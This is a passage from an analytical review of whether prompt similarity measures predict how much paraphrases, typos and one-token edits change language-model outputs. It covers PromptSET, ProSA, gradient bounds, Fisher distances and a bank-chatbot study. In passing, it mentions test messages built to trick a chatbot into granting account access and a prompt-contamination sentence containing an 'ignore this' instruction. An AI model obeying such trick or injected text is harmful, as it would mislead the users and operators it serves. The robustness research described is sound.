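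That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, much stronger than most of the correlations for similarity scores. This is probably partly because each prompt's performance is averaged over 625 requirements, which removes much of the noise in single answers. The variants also come from 100 different starting prompts, so some of the explained variance may reflect differences between those starting prompts. Developing the forecast required running 9,000 prompts on 625 requirements, or 5.6 million classifications per model. It could save money only if the same features also predicted performance on other tasks, and Motger and colleagues leave that question to future work.

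Another option is to run the prompt on a few examples and combine the results with what is known about similar prompts. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, treat each test as a coin toss with an unknown chance of success. If earlier evidence is worth *α* successes and *β* failures, then after *a* passes and *b* failures the estimated success rate is

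(*α* + *a*) / (*α* + *β* + *a* + *b*)

With almost no earlier evidence (*α* = *β* = 1), three passes in a row give an estimate of 4/5, or 80%. If a similar prompt has succeeded on 9 of 20 related tasks (*α* = 10, *β* = 12), the same three passes give only 13/25, or 52%. The full method averages over several similar prompts and gives less weight to those whose record doesn't match the new results.

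Zheng and colleagues use similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, only to find related tasks. They judge an earlier prompt similar to a new one by whether the two succeed and fail on the same tasks, regardless of wording. This method predicted success rates better than using the test results alone or treating all earlier prompts as equally relevant.

### Do similar questions fail together?

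In an earlier study, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) examined whether different questions with similar meanings, rather than variants of one question, also have similar results. They gave each benchmark question a performance vector, which lists how each of 8 to 14 models did on it. If four models score (1, 1, 0, 1) on one question and (1, 0, 0, 1) on another, the vectors match in three of four places, so their similarity is 0.75.

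They first checked whether such agreement exceeds chance by shuffling each model's results among the questions, which preserves the model's accuracy but breaks any link between particular questions. Comparison with the shuffled data showed that certain questions do tend to succeed and fail together.

The researchers tested whether similar meaning explains this. For each question, they measured how similar its embedding and performance vector were to those of every other question, and fitted a line relating the two similarities. They fitted a separate line for each question because pairs that share a question aren't independent. They then repeated this with 1,000 shuffled versions of the data and compared the slopes.

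Similarity of meaning was significantly related to performance for news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, but not for HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) or ANLI inputs (whether a statement follows from a passage). Unlike the other tasks, the summaries were scored by word overlap with a reference summary. Ailem and colleagues think this score depends on picking out the right names and other entities, which may be similarly hard in articles on the same topic.

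ANLI also includes notes by its question writers on why a model got each question wrong. Similarity between these notes did predict similar performance. For example, two questions about unrelated subjects might both have notes that the model can't do arithmetic. This suggests that a shared difficulty matters more than a shared topic. But a tester has no such note for a new prompt until somebody has seen a model fail on it and worked out why.

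### Confidence as a warning sign

A model's confidence in its answer may say more about robustness than similarity does. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured sensitivity by comparing every pair of prompts for the same question. If a model answers *c* of *n* prompts correctly, the score is

*S* = *c*(*n* − *c*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

This score is the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. With 12 prompts, one wrong answer gives 11/66 = 0.17, and three give 27/66 = 0.41. Twelve wrong answers give 0, so a low score can also mean that the model always fails.

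The paper tests three small models on CommonsenseQA and measures confidence as the probability of the likeliest answer, averaged over the 12 prompts. Confidence was highest on the questions with the least sensitivity, a result the paper shows in a bar chart without a correlation coefficient. This average can be computed only after running all 12 prompts, and on a multiple-choice question the model's answers are already known by then.

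Zhuo and colleagues also provide indirect evidence on similarity. They reworded open-ended requests from two benchmarks, and the average BERTScore between the reworded and original requests was 0.93 to 0.95 on both. On AlpacaEval, rewording changed the quality of a model's answers much less than switching between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 did. On the harder Arena-Hard, it changed quality almost as much as switching models. Some of that change may be ordinary variation in answers and grading, but the similarity scores did not predict the difference between the benchmarks.

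*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of confidence that is available before the edited question is run. It is the margin between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers to the original question. The study tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. It divided the questions that each model had first answered correctly into four groups by margin. In all six models, the group with the smallest margins had the most answers that became wrong after the edits.

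This is expected because close decisions flip most easily. But like entropy in the X-ray tests, the margin can't be used to tell which rewording of a question is riskiest. Predicting that requires taking the edit into account as well. Cavanagh and colleagues do this by using gradients at the original prompt to estimate how the model will respond to each change.

The amount of editing helps predict failure. Each French question had a lightly edited version and a heavily edited one that kept all the light edits and added more. In all six models, average accuracy was lower on the light version than on the original, and lower still on the heavy version. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 74.0% to 73.2% and then 72.2%. The kind of edit also mattered. With about 10% of words altered, keyboard typos lowered accuracy more than missing accents did in every model.

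Confidence measured on the variant itself can mislead. When Qwen3-14B was about 46% confident, it was right 51% of the time on original questions but only 34% of the time on heavily edited ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a related check that keeps the answer fixed, rewords the prompt and measures how much the confidence estimate changes.

### The search for the worst paraphrase

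Cao and colleagues, whose rankings of ten hand-checked paraphrases differed widely between models, also tried to identify each model's worst wording in advance. A judge model preferred Llama 2 70B's answers to GPT-4's 54.9% of the time with the best wording of each request, but 9.4% of the time with the worst. Part of this gap comes from comparing the highest and lowest of eleven scores. With only two wordings per request, the average gap was 16 points instead of 45.

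The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. All three Llama 2 models shared the same worst wording for about 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models did for 13%. If each model's worst wording were random, the figures would be about 1% and 9%. A forecast therefore needs information about the model, and the researchers tried four sources of it:

- **Perplexity.** They correlated the perplexity of the eleven wordings with performance, separately for each request. Positive and negative correlations were about equally common, so a tester couldn't know whether to prefer the more or the less predictable wording.
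- **Familiarity.** The probabilities of the least likely words in a prompt can indicate whether the model saw similar text in training. These had only weak correlations with performance, none statistically significant.
- **Hidden states.** They trained a small network to pick the better of two wordings from Llama 2 7B's hidden states. Its accuracy was close to 50%, both on new wordings of familiar requests and on new requests.
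- **The model's own opinion.** They asked four models which of two wordings would lead to a better answer. The models were right 50–53% of the time over all pairs. When the choice was between the best and the worst wording, Llama 2 70B was right 59% of the time and the others 50–51%.

Unlike the PromptSET scores, most of these tests compare wordings of the same request, so recognising hard requests doesn't help prediction. This may explain why the results are much closer to chance. But the set is small, the answers are open-ended, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Noise in the judge's scores would also make the worst wording harder to predict.

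The researchers had more success averaging the model's next-word probabilities over all the wordings than trying to predict failure. With averaging, Llama 2 70B scored 31.4%, slightly above its 29.2% average for single wordings and far above its score on the worst one. However, averaging lowered the 13B model's average from 24.0% to 17.3%, and it takes several times as much computation.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, used the same 100 requests and reported that distance between hidden states does indicate the worst wording. In Llama 2 13B, the distance from the original request to its worst paraphrase had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the loss in quality. This correlation is across requests and uses only the worst paraphrase of each, which the researchers could identify only after running all ten. They also found that the worst paraphrase was further from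 the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. It would be fairer to compare that distance with the distances from the original to the other nine paraphrases, since originals may lie further from all of GPT-4's paraphrases than those paraphrases do from one another.

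## Distances between the model's own internal states

Most of the similarity scores discussed so far depend only on the two prompts, so they predict the same risk for every model. A distance between hidden states can differ from model to model, because each model represents the prompts differently. A tester has to run the variant through at least part of the model to measure this distance, but doesn't have to generate or grade an answer.

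Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that hidden-state similarity can predict a model's behavior when text-embedding similarity does not. They studied which instructions bring back a suppressed habit of writing in capitals. Across instructions, the habit's return had Spearman correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 (in two models) with hidden-state similarity to the training examples, but −0.24 and −0.19 with text-embedding similarity to the training instruction. However, they chose the layer that gave the highest correlation, and they measured whether a habit returned, not whether answers changed after a paraphrase.

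### How distance limits the change in an answer

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) derives a limit on how much an answer's probability can change when the hidden state moves a given distance. At some layer, let **h**₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt, **h**₁ the hidden state for the variant, and Δ**h** = **h**₁ − **h**₀. Let *f*(**h**) be the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question.

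They start with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats *f* as a straight line near **h**₀:

*f*(**h**₁) ≈ *f*(**h**₀) + **g** · Δ**h**

The gradient **g** lists how fast *f* changes as each number in **h**₀ changes. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, with **g** = (3, −1) and Δ**h** = (0.1, 0.2). The estimated change in log probability is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product **g** · Δ**h** can't be larger than the two vectors' lengths multiplied together. The approximate limit is therefore

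|*f*(**h**₁) − *f*(**h**₀)| ≤ ‖**g**‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖

In the example, the lengths are 3.16 and 0.22, so the limit is 0.71, about seven times the estimated change. The estimate reaches the limit only if the hidden state moves exactly along or against the gradient.

A short distance between hidden states can allow a larger change in the output than a long one, because the limit also depends on the length of the gradient. If the hidden states are 2 apart and the gradient has length 2, the log probability can change by up to 4, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of about 55. For a different question, the hidden states might be 70 apart but the gradient only 0.05 long. The log probability can then change by at most 3.5, and the probability by a factor of about 33.

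This can't happen with two variants of the same prompt at the same layer. Liu and Chu compute the gradient at the original prompt, so both variants have the same gradient, and only their distances from the original determine which has the higher limit. The gradient can help identify sensitive prompts, but not the riskiest wording of one prompt.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, it gives only an upper limit, so a high limit doesn't mean a large change is likely. Second, it leaves out the higher-order terms, which describe how the gradient changes as the hidden state moves. These terms are negligible for tiny movements, but the distances in real models are large, so the real change can exceed the limit. For example, if the gradient is zero at the original, the limit is zero however far away the variant is.

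*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approximation to estimate how far the final hidden state can move before the next-token distribution changes by more than a chosen amount. Among 309 varied prompts, this safe distance was larger when the model spread its probability over more words (*r* = 0.95) and tended to be smaller when the likeliest word had a bigger lead (*r* = −0.40). A large safe distance therefore doesn't rule out a change in the likeliest word when the top two are nearly tied.

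### Tests on eleven small models

Liu and Chu tested their analysis on 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none with more than about 4 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each question into 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states for different templates grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last layers. The gradient shrank, but the product of the gradient and the distance still rose.

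They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier they trained, which at first brought pictures of the same class closer together. But they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have scaled the language models' hidden states this way, because distances there reached 70. Two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are 0.28 apart if each has length 1, but about 70 apart if each has length 250. The distances could therefore be growing just because the hidden states get longer.

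The rising product doesn't show that the models push prompts apart either. At every layer, the formula is supposed to give an upper limit on the same final change in the answer's probability, so a higher product in later layers makes the limit looser without making the change larger.

The templates also end differently, which should affect the next word. Some end with "Answer:", while others stop right after the last option. It makes sense for a model to give the letter B a higher probability after "Answer:", even if its eventual answer would be B in both cases. This may partly explain why the template influenced the next-word scores more than the question did in nine of the 11 models.

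In a separate test, Liu and Chu compared three kinds of edits to the prompt: typos in up to three words; up to three changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation; and paraphrases in which GPT-5.4 replaced one to three words with equivalents. In most combinations of model and dataset, typos moved the hidden state furthest and paraphrases moved it least. Liu and Chu infer from these distances that typos are riskier, but they did not compare how much each kind of edit changed the answers. The retrieval study did find that typos caused more harm than formal rewording. Liu and Chu also compared the effects of replacing and rearranging words in the template, but their main text and appendix are inconsistent about which moved the hidden state more.

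To relate the limit to actual sensitivity, they averaged it over each model's layers and compared it with the sensitivity score from *ProSA*, which measures how often one wording succeeds where another fails. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to have higher sensitivity scores. They call the correlation strong in their abstract, but each family contains only two or three models. The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't show that distance can rank the variants of one prompt.

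Finally, they tried forcing the distance to zero. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers finish. They then compared the result with the equivalent prompt's normal output. These are the average differences in log probability for Qwen1.5 4B on one dataset:

| Where they replaced the hidden state | Average difference |
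|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 |

Copying part of one computation into another shrank the difference between their outputs in all 11 models and at every depth. Liu and Chu take this as proof that distance causes sensitivity. But such copying should bring the outputs closer anyway, especially when few layers remain, so the experiment doesn't show that variants at a shorter distance change the answer less.

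It also shows that the formula is incomplete. The formula gives a limit of zero when the distance is zero, yet an average difference of 1.66 remained after the earliest replacement. This is presumably because the replacement changed only the last token's hidden state, while later layers also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, which still differed.

### Movement that affects the answer

A hidden state can move far without affecting the answer if it moves in an irrelevant direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this in 15 models that answered multiple-choice questions about photographs of species and landmarks. When they paraphrased the question or used a closer or more distant photograph, only 2.2% of the movement was in directions that affect the choice between the options. If this is a share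 of squared distance, the differences between the options' scores would typically change by at most 15% (√0.022) of the Cauchy–Schwarz limit.

They then tested how well different measures identify flips. The baseline uses how far the model's original answer leads the alternatives, which model it is, the kind of change and the question template. Each of the other rows adds one measure to this baseline.

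| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.835 |
| Baseline and distance in four random directions | 0.861 |
| Baseline and total distance | 0.868 |
| Baseline and distance in the directions that affect the choice | 0.884 |
| Baseline and estimated loss of the original answer's lead | 0.901 |

The last measure multiplies the movement by the gradients to estimate how much each option's score will change, then compares the result with the original answer's lead. It improves on the baseline by about twice as much as total distance does. This result supports taking the model's response into account, as Cavanagh and colleagues do with their Fisher distance for bank-chatbot messages. But the measure requires running each variant through about 80% of the model's layers. The test also pools different questions, so it doesn't show how well any of these measures would rank different wordings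 of the same question.

### Hidden states compared with a simple count

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, presented each question in eight layouts by changing the capitals and spacing around labels such as "Question:". In Llama 3.1 8B, pairs of layouts with more distant hidden states led to the same answer less often. Depending on the task and prompting method, Spearman's coefficient was between −0.31 and −0.64 in the layer with the strongest relation. Counting how many of the three layout features differed worked almost as well, and a tester can do that without running the model. The average coefficient over 17 settings, calculated here from their tables, was −0.46 for distance in the best layer, −0.27 for distance averaged over all layers, and −0.42 for the count. Eight layouts make only 28 pairs, and the published p-values for the count match a sample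 of that size, so the correlations apparently use results aggregated over questions and provide little information about single questions.

### Training on artificial paraphrases

Fu and Barez based a training method on their finding that the worst paraphrases tend to be further from the original in hidden-state space. They couldn't easily get a language model to write paraphrases at a chosen distance, so they changed the hidden states directly. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, alternates between two steps.

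In one step, it adds a vector **δ** to the hidden states at one layer and makes the vector as long as possible without changing the model's loss by more than a small amount *ε*:

maximise ‖**δ**‖ while |loss with **δ** − loss without **δ**| ≤ *ε*

The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to a good reference answer. Fu and Barez use the limit on the loss to keep the vector similar to a real paraphrase. In the other step, they hold the vector fixed and train the model to produce the reference answer despite it.

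The search for **δ** therefore targets long movements that hardly affect the reference answer's probability, and it seems to find them. When *ε* was 0.10, the vector kept growing while the penalty for breaking the limit kept falling, which suggests that the average loss stayed within the limit. This is evidence against using distance alone as a predictor, since a hidden state can keep moving further without making the reference answer much less likely.

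The test of the method used the requests and paraphrases that Cao and colleagues compiled. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's when the model received the worst wording of each request. The figures for Llama 2 13B come from only 40 of the 100 requests.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
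| Adding paraphrases to the training data | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
| Training for consistent answers to paraphrases | 3.09% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
| Ordinary latent adversarial training | 2.04% | 1.38% | 2.50% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

The new method gained about 0.6 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, it had the highest average over all wordings, but at least one other method did better with the worst wordings. The smallest gain, 0.55 points, may well be noise. The paper gives two worst-case figures for Llama 3 8B after the same kind of training, 1.99% and 4.98%, and they differ by much more than that gain.

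Ordinary latent adversarial training also adds a vector to the hidden states, but it chooses the vector to harm the answer and limits its length. It did about as well as the new training on two of the three models, so these results don't show that making the vector long is what helps. Wording still mattered a great deal after the new training. Llama 3 8B's win rate was 49.79% with the best wording of each request and 1.99% with the worst.

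### Distance and step-by-step reasoning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, derived a similar limit for models that reason in several steps before answering. They assume that a change in the previous step's hidden state affects the next one by at most a factor *γ*, and that a change in the prompt's embedding adds at most *C* times its size at every step. After *K* steps, the limit is

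change in the final state ≤ [*Aγ*ᴷ + *C*(1 − *γ*ᴷ)/(1 − *γ*)] × change in the prompt

where *A* is the largest change in the first state relative to the change in the prompt. If *γ* is below 1, the factor in square brackets approaches *C*/(1 − *γ*) as the number of steps grows, so the limit never reaches zero, however long the model reasons.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that extra steps lower the limit, but their definitions imply that extra steps raise it. The first state depends only on the prompt, so *A* can't be larger than *C*, and the factor therefore rises with each step. For example, if *γ* = 0.5 and *A* = *C* = 0.4, the factor is 0.60 after one step and 0.75 after three, and it approaches 0.80.

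In the experiments, answers did generally vary less when the model took more steps, up to a point. The spread of a question's prompts in embedding space and the variation in its answers had a correlation of 0.62. But this figure pools three datasets and four models, and the models differ greatly in stability. On the mathematics questions, the average variation was 0.475 for Llama 2 7B and 0.097 for Qwen3 8B, on a scale where 0 means identical answers. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between models. The prompts also came from automatic prompt-improvement tools, which may add useful instructions as well as reword existing ones.

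## Bank-chatbot messages: distances weighted by the model's response

Cavanagh and colleagues tested the hypothesis most directly, by comparing rewordings of the same message for each of 200 messages. Most other tests of hidden-state distance pooled different questions or compared whole models. Ordinary distances between the prompts' embeddings poorly predicted how much a rewording changed the output. A distance weighted by the model's response predicted it very well, but computing that distance takes more work than running the reworded prompt.

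### Fifty one-token edits to each message

The researchers started with short English messages to a fictional bank. Some are routine requests, some contain negations or typos, and some try to trick the chatbot ("My dad forgot his password, give me access to his account"). They made 50 variants of each message by replacing one token with one of its 40 nearest neighbours among the model's token embeddings. Typical replacements are "works" for "work" and "on" for "in".

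Each message has 51 versions, counting the original, and these form 1,275 pairs. That makes 255,000 pairs for each of two small models. Qwen3-0.6B is a chat model with about 600 million parameters. GPT-2-small, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and was trained only to continue text.

The outcome is the symmetric divergence between the next-token distributions for the two versions. Cavanagh and colleagues computed a Spearman correlation within each message and averaged the 200 results. The researchers compared the model's probabilities rather than sampled replies, so random variation between runs can't weaken these correlations.

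However, the study didn't check that the edits preserve meaning. Changing "my account" to "your account" changes whose account the customer is asking about, so the reply should probably change too. The study therefore tests whether a distance predicts how much the output changes, whether or not it should change.

### How the Fisher distance works

Euclidean distance weights every direction of change in the embeddings equally, while the Fisher distance gives more weight to directions that have more effect on the model's output probabilities. A long shift in the embeddings that has little effect on those probabilities can therefore have a smaller Fisher distance than a short shift in a more sensitive direction. Liu and Chu's gradient limit depends on how far the hidden state moves, but not on the direction.

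Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let **x**₀ be the embeddings of the original prompt, **x**₁ those of the edited one, and **δ** = **x**₁ − **x**₀. The gradients at a point **x** give an estimate *s*ᵥ of how much the change **δ** would raise the score of each token *v*. The Fisher length of the change, measured at **x**, is

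*d*(**x**, **δ**) = √[Σ *p*ᵥ(*s*ᵥ − *s̄*)²]

where *p*ᵥ is the token's probability at **x** and *s̄* is the average of the *s*ᵥ, weighted by those probabilities. If every score rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the length is zero. For small changes, the divergence is about half the square of this length.

The result depends on where one measures it. Cavanagh and colleagues tried three options:

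- **At one prompt:** *d*(**x**₀, **δ**)
- **At both prompts:** ½[*d*(**x**₀, **δ**) + *d*(**x**₁, **δ**)]
- **Along the path:** ∫₀¹ *d*(**x**₀ + *t***δ**, **δ**) d*t*

The path is a straight line from the original embeddings to the edited ones, and the integral averages the length over all points on it. The researchers approximated the integral using six evenly spaced points.

Suppose a model can only output "yes" or "no", and moving along the path steadily raises the score of "yes" by 4 relative to "no", taking its probability from 12% to 88%. With two words, the formula becomes 4 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is 1.30 at either end and 2.00 in the middle, where the two words are equally likely. Averaging along the path gives a distance of 1.73, very close to the 1.75 that corresponds to the actual divergence. Measuring only at one or both ends gives 1.30, because it leaves out the more sensitive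 region in between.

### Correlations for all pairs

The table shows the average Spearman correlation between each distance and the divergence. A positive value supports the hypothesis.

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, at both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, along the path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

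The path distance had a higher correlation than Euclidean distance on every message, for both models. Using ten segments instead of five raised its correlation on Qwen3 from 0.83 to 0.87 in a test on 40 of the messages.

Following the path matters more than using the Fisher formula. Cavanagh and colleagues also measured output change by the straight-line distance or the angle between the two lists of probabilities. Along the path, these alternatives reached 0.81 on Qwen3 and 0.86 to 0.87 on GPT-2.

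A high correlation for the path distance is also roughly what one would expect from calculus. The path distance adds up how much the output changes along the way from one prompt to the other, while the divergence compares only the outputs at the two ends. The two should usually track each other unless later changes reverse many of the earlier ones. The correlations of 0.84 and 0.91 suggest that such reversals are rare and that six points are enough to follow the output reasonably well.

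### Nearly equal distances

Euclidean and cosine distance were unlikely to predict the output changes well, because the versions of a message were all about equally far apart. The standard deviation of the Euclidean distances within a message was about 15% of their average on Qwen3 and 19% on GPT-2. The output changes varied far more. On the square-root scale the researchers use, one pair in ten changed by at least 2.7 times the median on Qwen3 and 3.8 times on GPT-2.

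As in the X-ray tests, a narrow range weakens a correlation. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) illustrates this with height and weight, which were considerably less correlated among the men in the sample than among the women because the men's heights varied less. The 0.21 on Qwen3 shows that Euclidean distance is of little use for ranking one-word edits, though it could still separate a one-word edit from a complete rewrite. A tester who has already filtered out dissimilar variants faces much the same problem with ranking those that remain.

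But the narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because distances varied more on GPT-2 than on Qwen3, yet they predicted GPT-2's output less well.

Another weakness is that these distances ignore context. They compare the embeddings of the input tokens, and a variant differs from its original in only one token, so the Euclidean distance between the two messages is just the distance between the old token's embedding and the new one's. Replacing "you" with "your" moves the embeddings equally far in every message, whether or not it affects the reply. Sentence embeddings reflect context and might have done better, but the study didn't include any.

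### Forecasting from the original prompt alone

The path distance doesn't save a tester any work. Each of its six points requires a pass through the model that computes gradients as well as the output, and the last point is the edited prompt. A single ordinary run of that prompt would give the exact divergence. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge this and see the path distance as evidence that the geometry is right and may yield a predictor that needs less computation.

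Measuring at the original prompt is the only option that avoids running the variant. To test it as a forecast, they used only the 50 pairs that join each original to its variants:

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher, at the original | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher, at the variant | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fisher, at both | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fisher, along the path | 0.90 | 0.94 |

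On Qwen3, the forecast from the original message was no better than Euclidean distance. Of the five variants it ranked as most disruptive, an average of 0.77 were among the actual five most disruptive, compared with 0.5 by chance and 1.39 on GPT-2. The forecast beat Euclidean distance on Qwen3 for messages that try to trick the chatbot (0.32 against 0.12), but this was only one of five groups and contained 17 messages.

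The better result on GPT-2 is also less relevant to a chatbot. GPT-2's prompt ended with the customer's last word, so its next token may have continued the customer's message. Qwen3's next token began a reply, because its prompt ended with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The forecast probably fails because replacing a whole token is too large a step. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the same kind of estimate on very small changes to the hidden states of 11 models. The actual divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.00, so the estimate is accurate close to the starting point. But in Cavanagh and colleagues' data, the Fisher length near the middle of the path was about 1.6 times its value at the ends on Qwen3, and about four times on GPT-2. Measurements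 taken at the original don't capture this rise. The size of the rise doesn't explain why the forecast worked better on GPT-2, where the rise was larger.

Measuring the model's response at the original input works better for ranking different questions. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses Fisher information to estimate how easily an added sentence, such as a claim about a country's capital, changes a model's answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the Spearman correlation between this estimate and the average effect of 128 added sentences was 0.76 for open questions and 0.47 for yes-or-no questions. But the estimate gives each question a single value, so it can't rank the variants of one question.

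Even the forecast from the original needs a separate gradient pass for each variant, which takes at least as much compute as running the model on that variant. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest computing the full table of weights once per message, after which scoring each variant would take only a multiplication. For Qwen3, an exact table would take roughly a thousand passes. That would be wasteful for 50 variants but could save compute in a search through every possible one-token edit, if the forecast were accurate enough to be useful.

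### A stolen card and a reply in French

One message reads "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Qwen3 replies in English, apologises and asks for details. When "Vous" replaces "you", the whole reply is in French. The table shows the size of the change (the square root of the divergence) for some of the 50 variants:

| Edit | Change in output | Language of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "you" to "Vous" | 1.99 | French |
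| "you" to "vous" | 1.95 | French |
| "can" to "pueden" | 1.28 | Spanish |
| "my" to "meine" | 1.21 | German |
| "shut" to "shuts" | 0.045 | English |
| "down" to "downs" | 0.038 | English |

The first four edits are the most disruptive. Euclidean distance ranked the two French edits 32nd and 44th, and the Fisher distance at the original ranked them 26th and 42nd, but the path distance ranked them second and first. Over all 50 variants, the path distance had a correlation of 0.88 with the change in output, compared with −0.17 for Euclidean distance and −0.39 for the Fisher distance at the original. The variants that the Fisher distance at the original ranked as farther away therefore tended to change the output less.

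These edits appear in the test because Qwen3's embeddings place translations close together. The model switches language because the system prompt tells it to respond in the customer's language, and a French word is some evidence of which language that is. Most English-speaking customers would still find a French reply useless, but the model is arguably following its instructions badly rather than ignoring them.

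An answer can also change language and still be correct. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before English trivia questions, and included in it an instruction to ignore the sentence. Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers. Of the 148 answers that were correct without the sentence and switched script with it, 120 were still correct. The other four models almost never switched, so the effect of foreign words depends heavily on the model.

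### Function words and word endings

Cavanagh and colleagues sorted the edits into three kinds. Function words include prepositions, pronouns and determiners. Inflections change a word's form but keep its stem, as in "work" and "works". In the table, rank runs from 0 for the mildest edit of a message to 1 for the most disruptive, and "Euclidean rank" is the edits' rank by Euclidean distance on the same scale.

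| Kind of edit | Qwen3: median change | Qwen3: actual rank | Qwen3: Euclidean rank | GPT-2: median change | GPT-2: actual rank | GPT-2: Euclidean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function word | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Inflection | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Function-word edits changed the output most on both models, and inflections changed it least. On GPT-2, Euclidean distance wrongly ranked function-word edits as the mildest. The Fisher distance at the original made the same error on both models, whereas the path distance put every kind of edit within 0.015 of its actual average rank.

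A good model should produce some of this order. Replacing "to" with "from" can reverse a transfer, but adding an "s" to "work" rarely changes a request. An accurate measure of meaning might therefore have predicted part of the effect, but the study didn't test one. On Qwen3, the function-word group also includes translations like "Vous", which may explain some of the group's larger effect on that model.

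The kind of edit is known before anyone runs a variant, so it can also be used as a predictor. By a rough calculation from the published averages, ranking the edits by kind alone would give a correlation of about 0.3 on Qwen3 and 0.1 on GPT-2. The Qwen3 figure is higher than the 0.22 for the Fisher distance at the original, but the order of the three kinds comes from the same data and would need testing on new messages. As in the retrieval study, the kind of change can be a better predictor than a measure of its size.

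The order may not hold for other outcomes. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) replaced or removed each word in general instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step" and checked whether the final answers or translations changed. Nouns made up 47–66% of the words with a significant effect, depending on the model. This share partly reflects how many nouns the instructions contain, so it doesn't show that a given noun is riskier than a preposition. But it is a reason not to assume function words matter most in every prompt.

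### The first token, and edits of equal length

The divergence covers only the first token of the reply, which is often a conventional opening. A shift from "Sorry" to "I" can produce a large divergence even if the advice that follows is the same. Two replies can also start with "I" but give opposite instructions.

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, show that a large change in the first token's probability needn't mean a worse answer. They made Qwen2.5-7B begin its solutions to GSM8K problems with either its most likely first token or its twentieth most likely. The most likely token was about 50,000 times more probable on average, yet accuracy was 87.7% with it and 85.4% with the twentieth. The first token did still affect how the rest of the solution went.

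*My Answer is C* (2024) found that in multiple-choice tests, first-token probabilities often don't match the answer a chat model writes. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were. Results based on the first token may therefore exaggerate how much a rewording affects what the customer reads.

The two models are also far smaller than the ones companies now use for chatbots. The computation for Qwen3-0.6B alone took about five hours on a graphics processor. Cavanagh and colleagues say the exact method would be infeasible for the largest models, but they hope approximations will make it practical.

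Finally, the method can compare only prompts with the same number of tokens, because it subtracts their embeddings position by position. It can't handle an added "please", a missing word or a sentence in a different order. The source messages include 30 requests, each phrased in four ways, but the study never compares those phrasings with one another. It therefore provides no evidence about the full paraphrases that customers would send.
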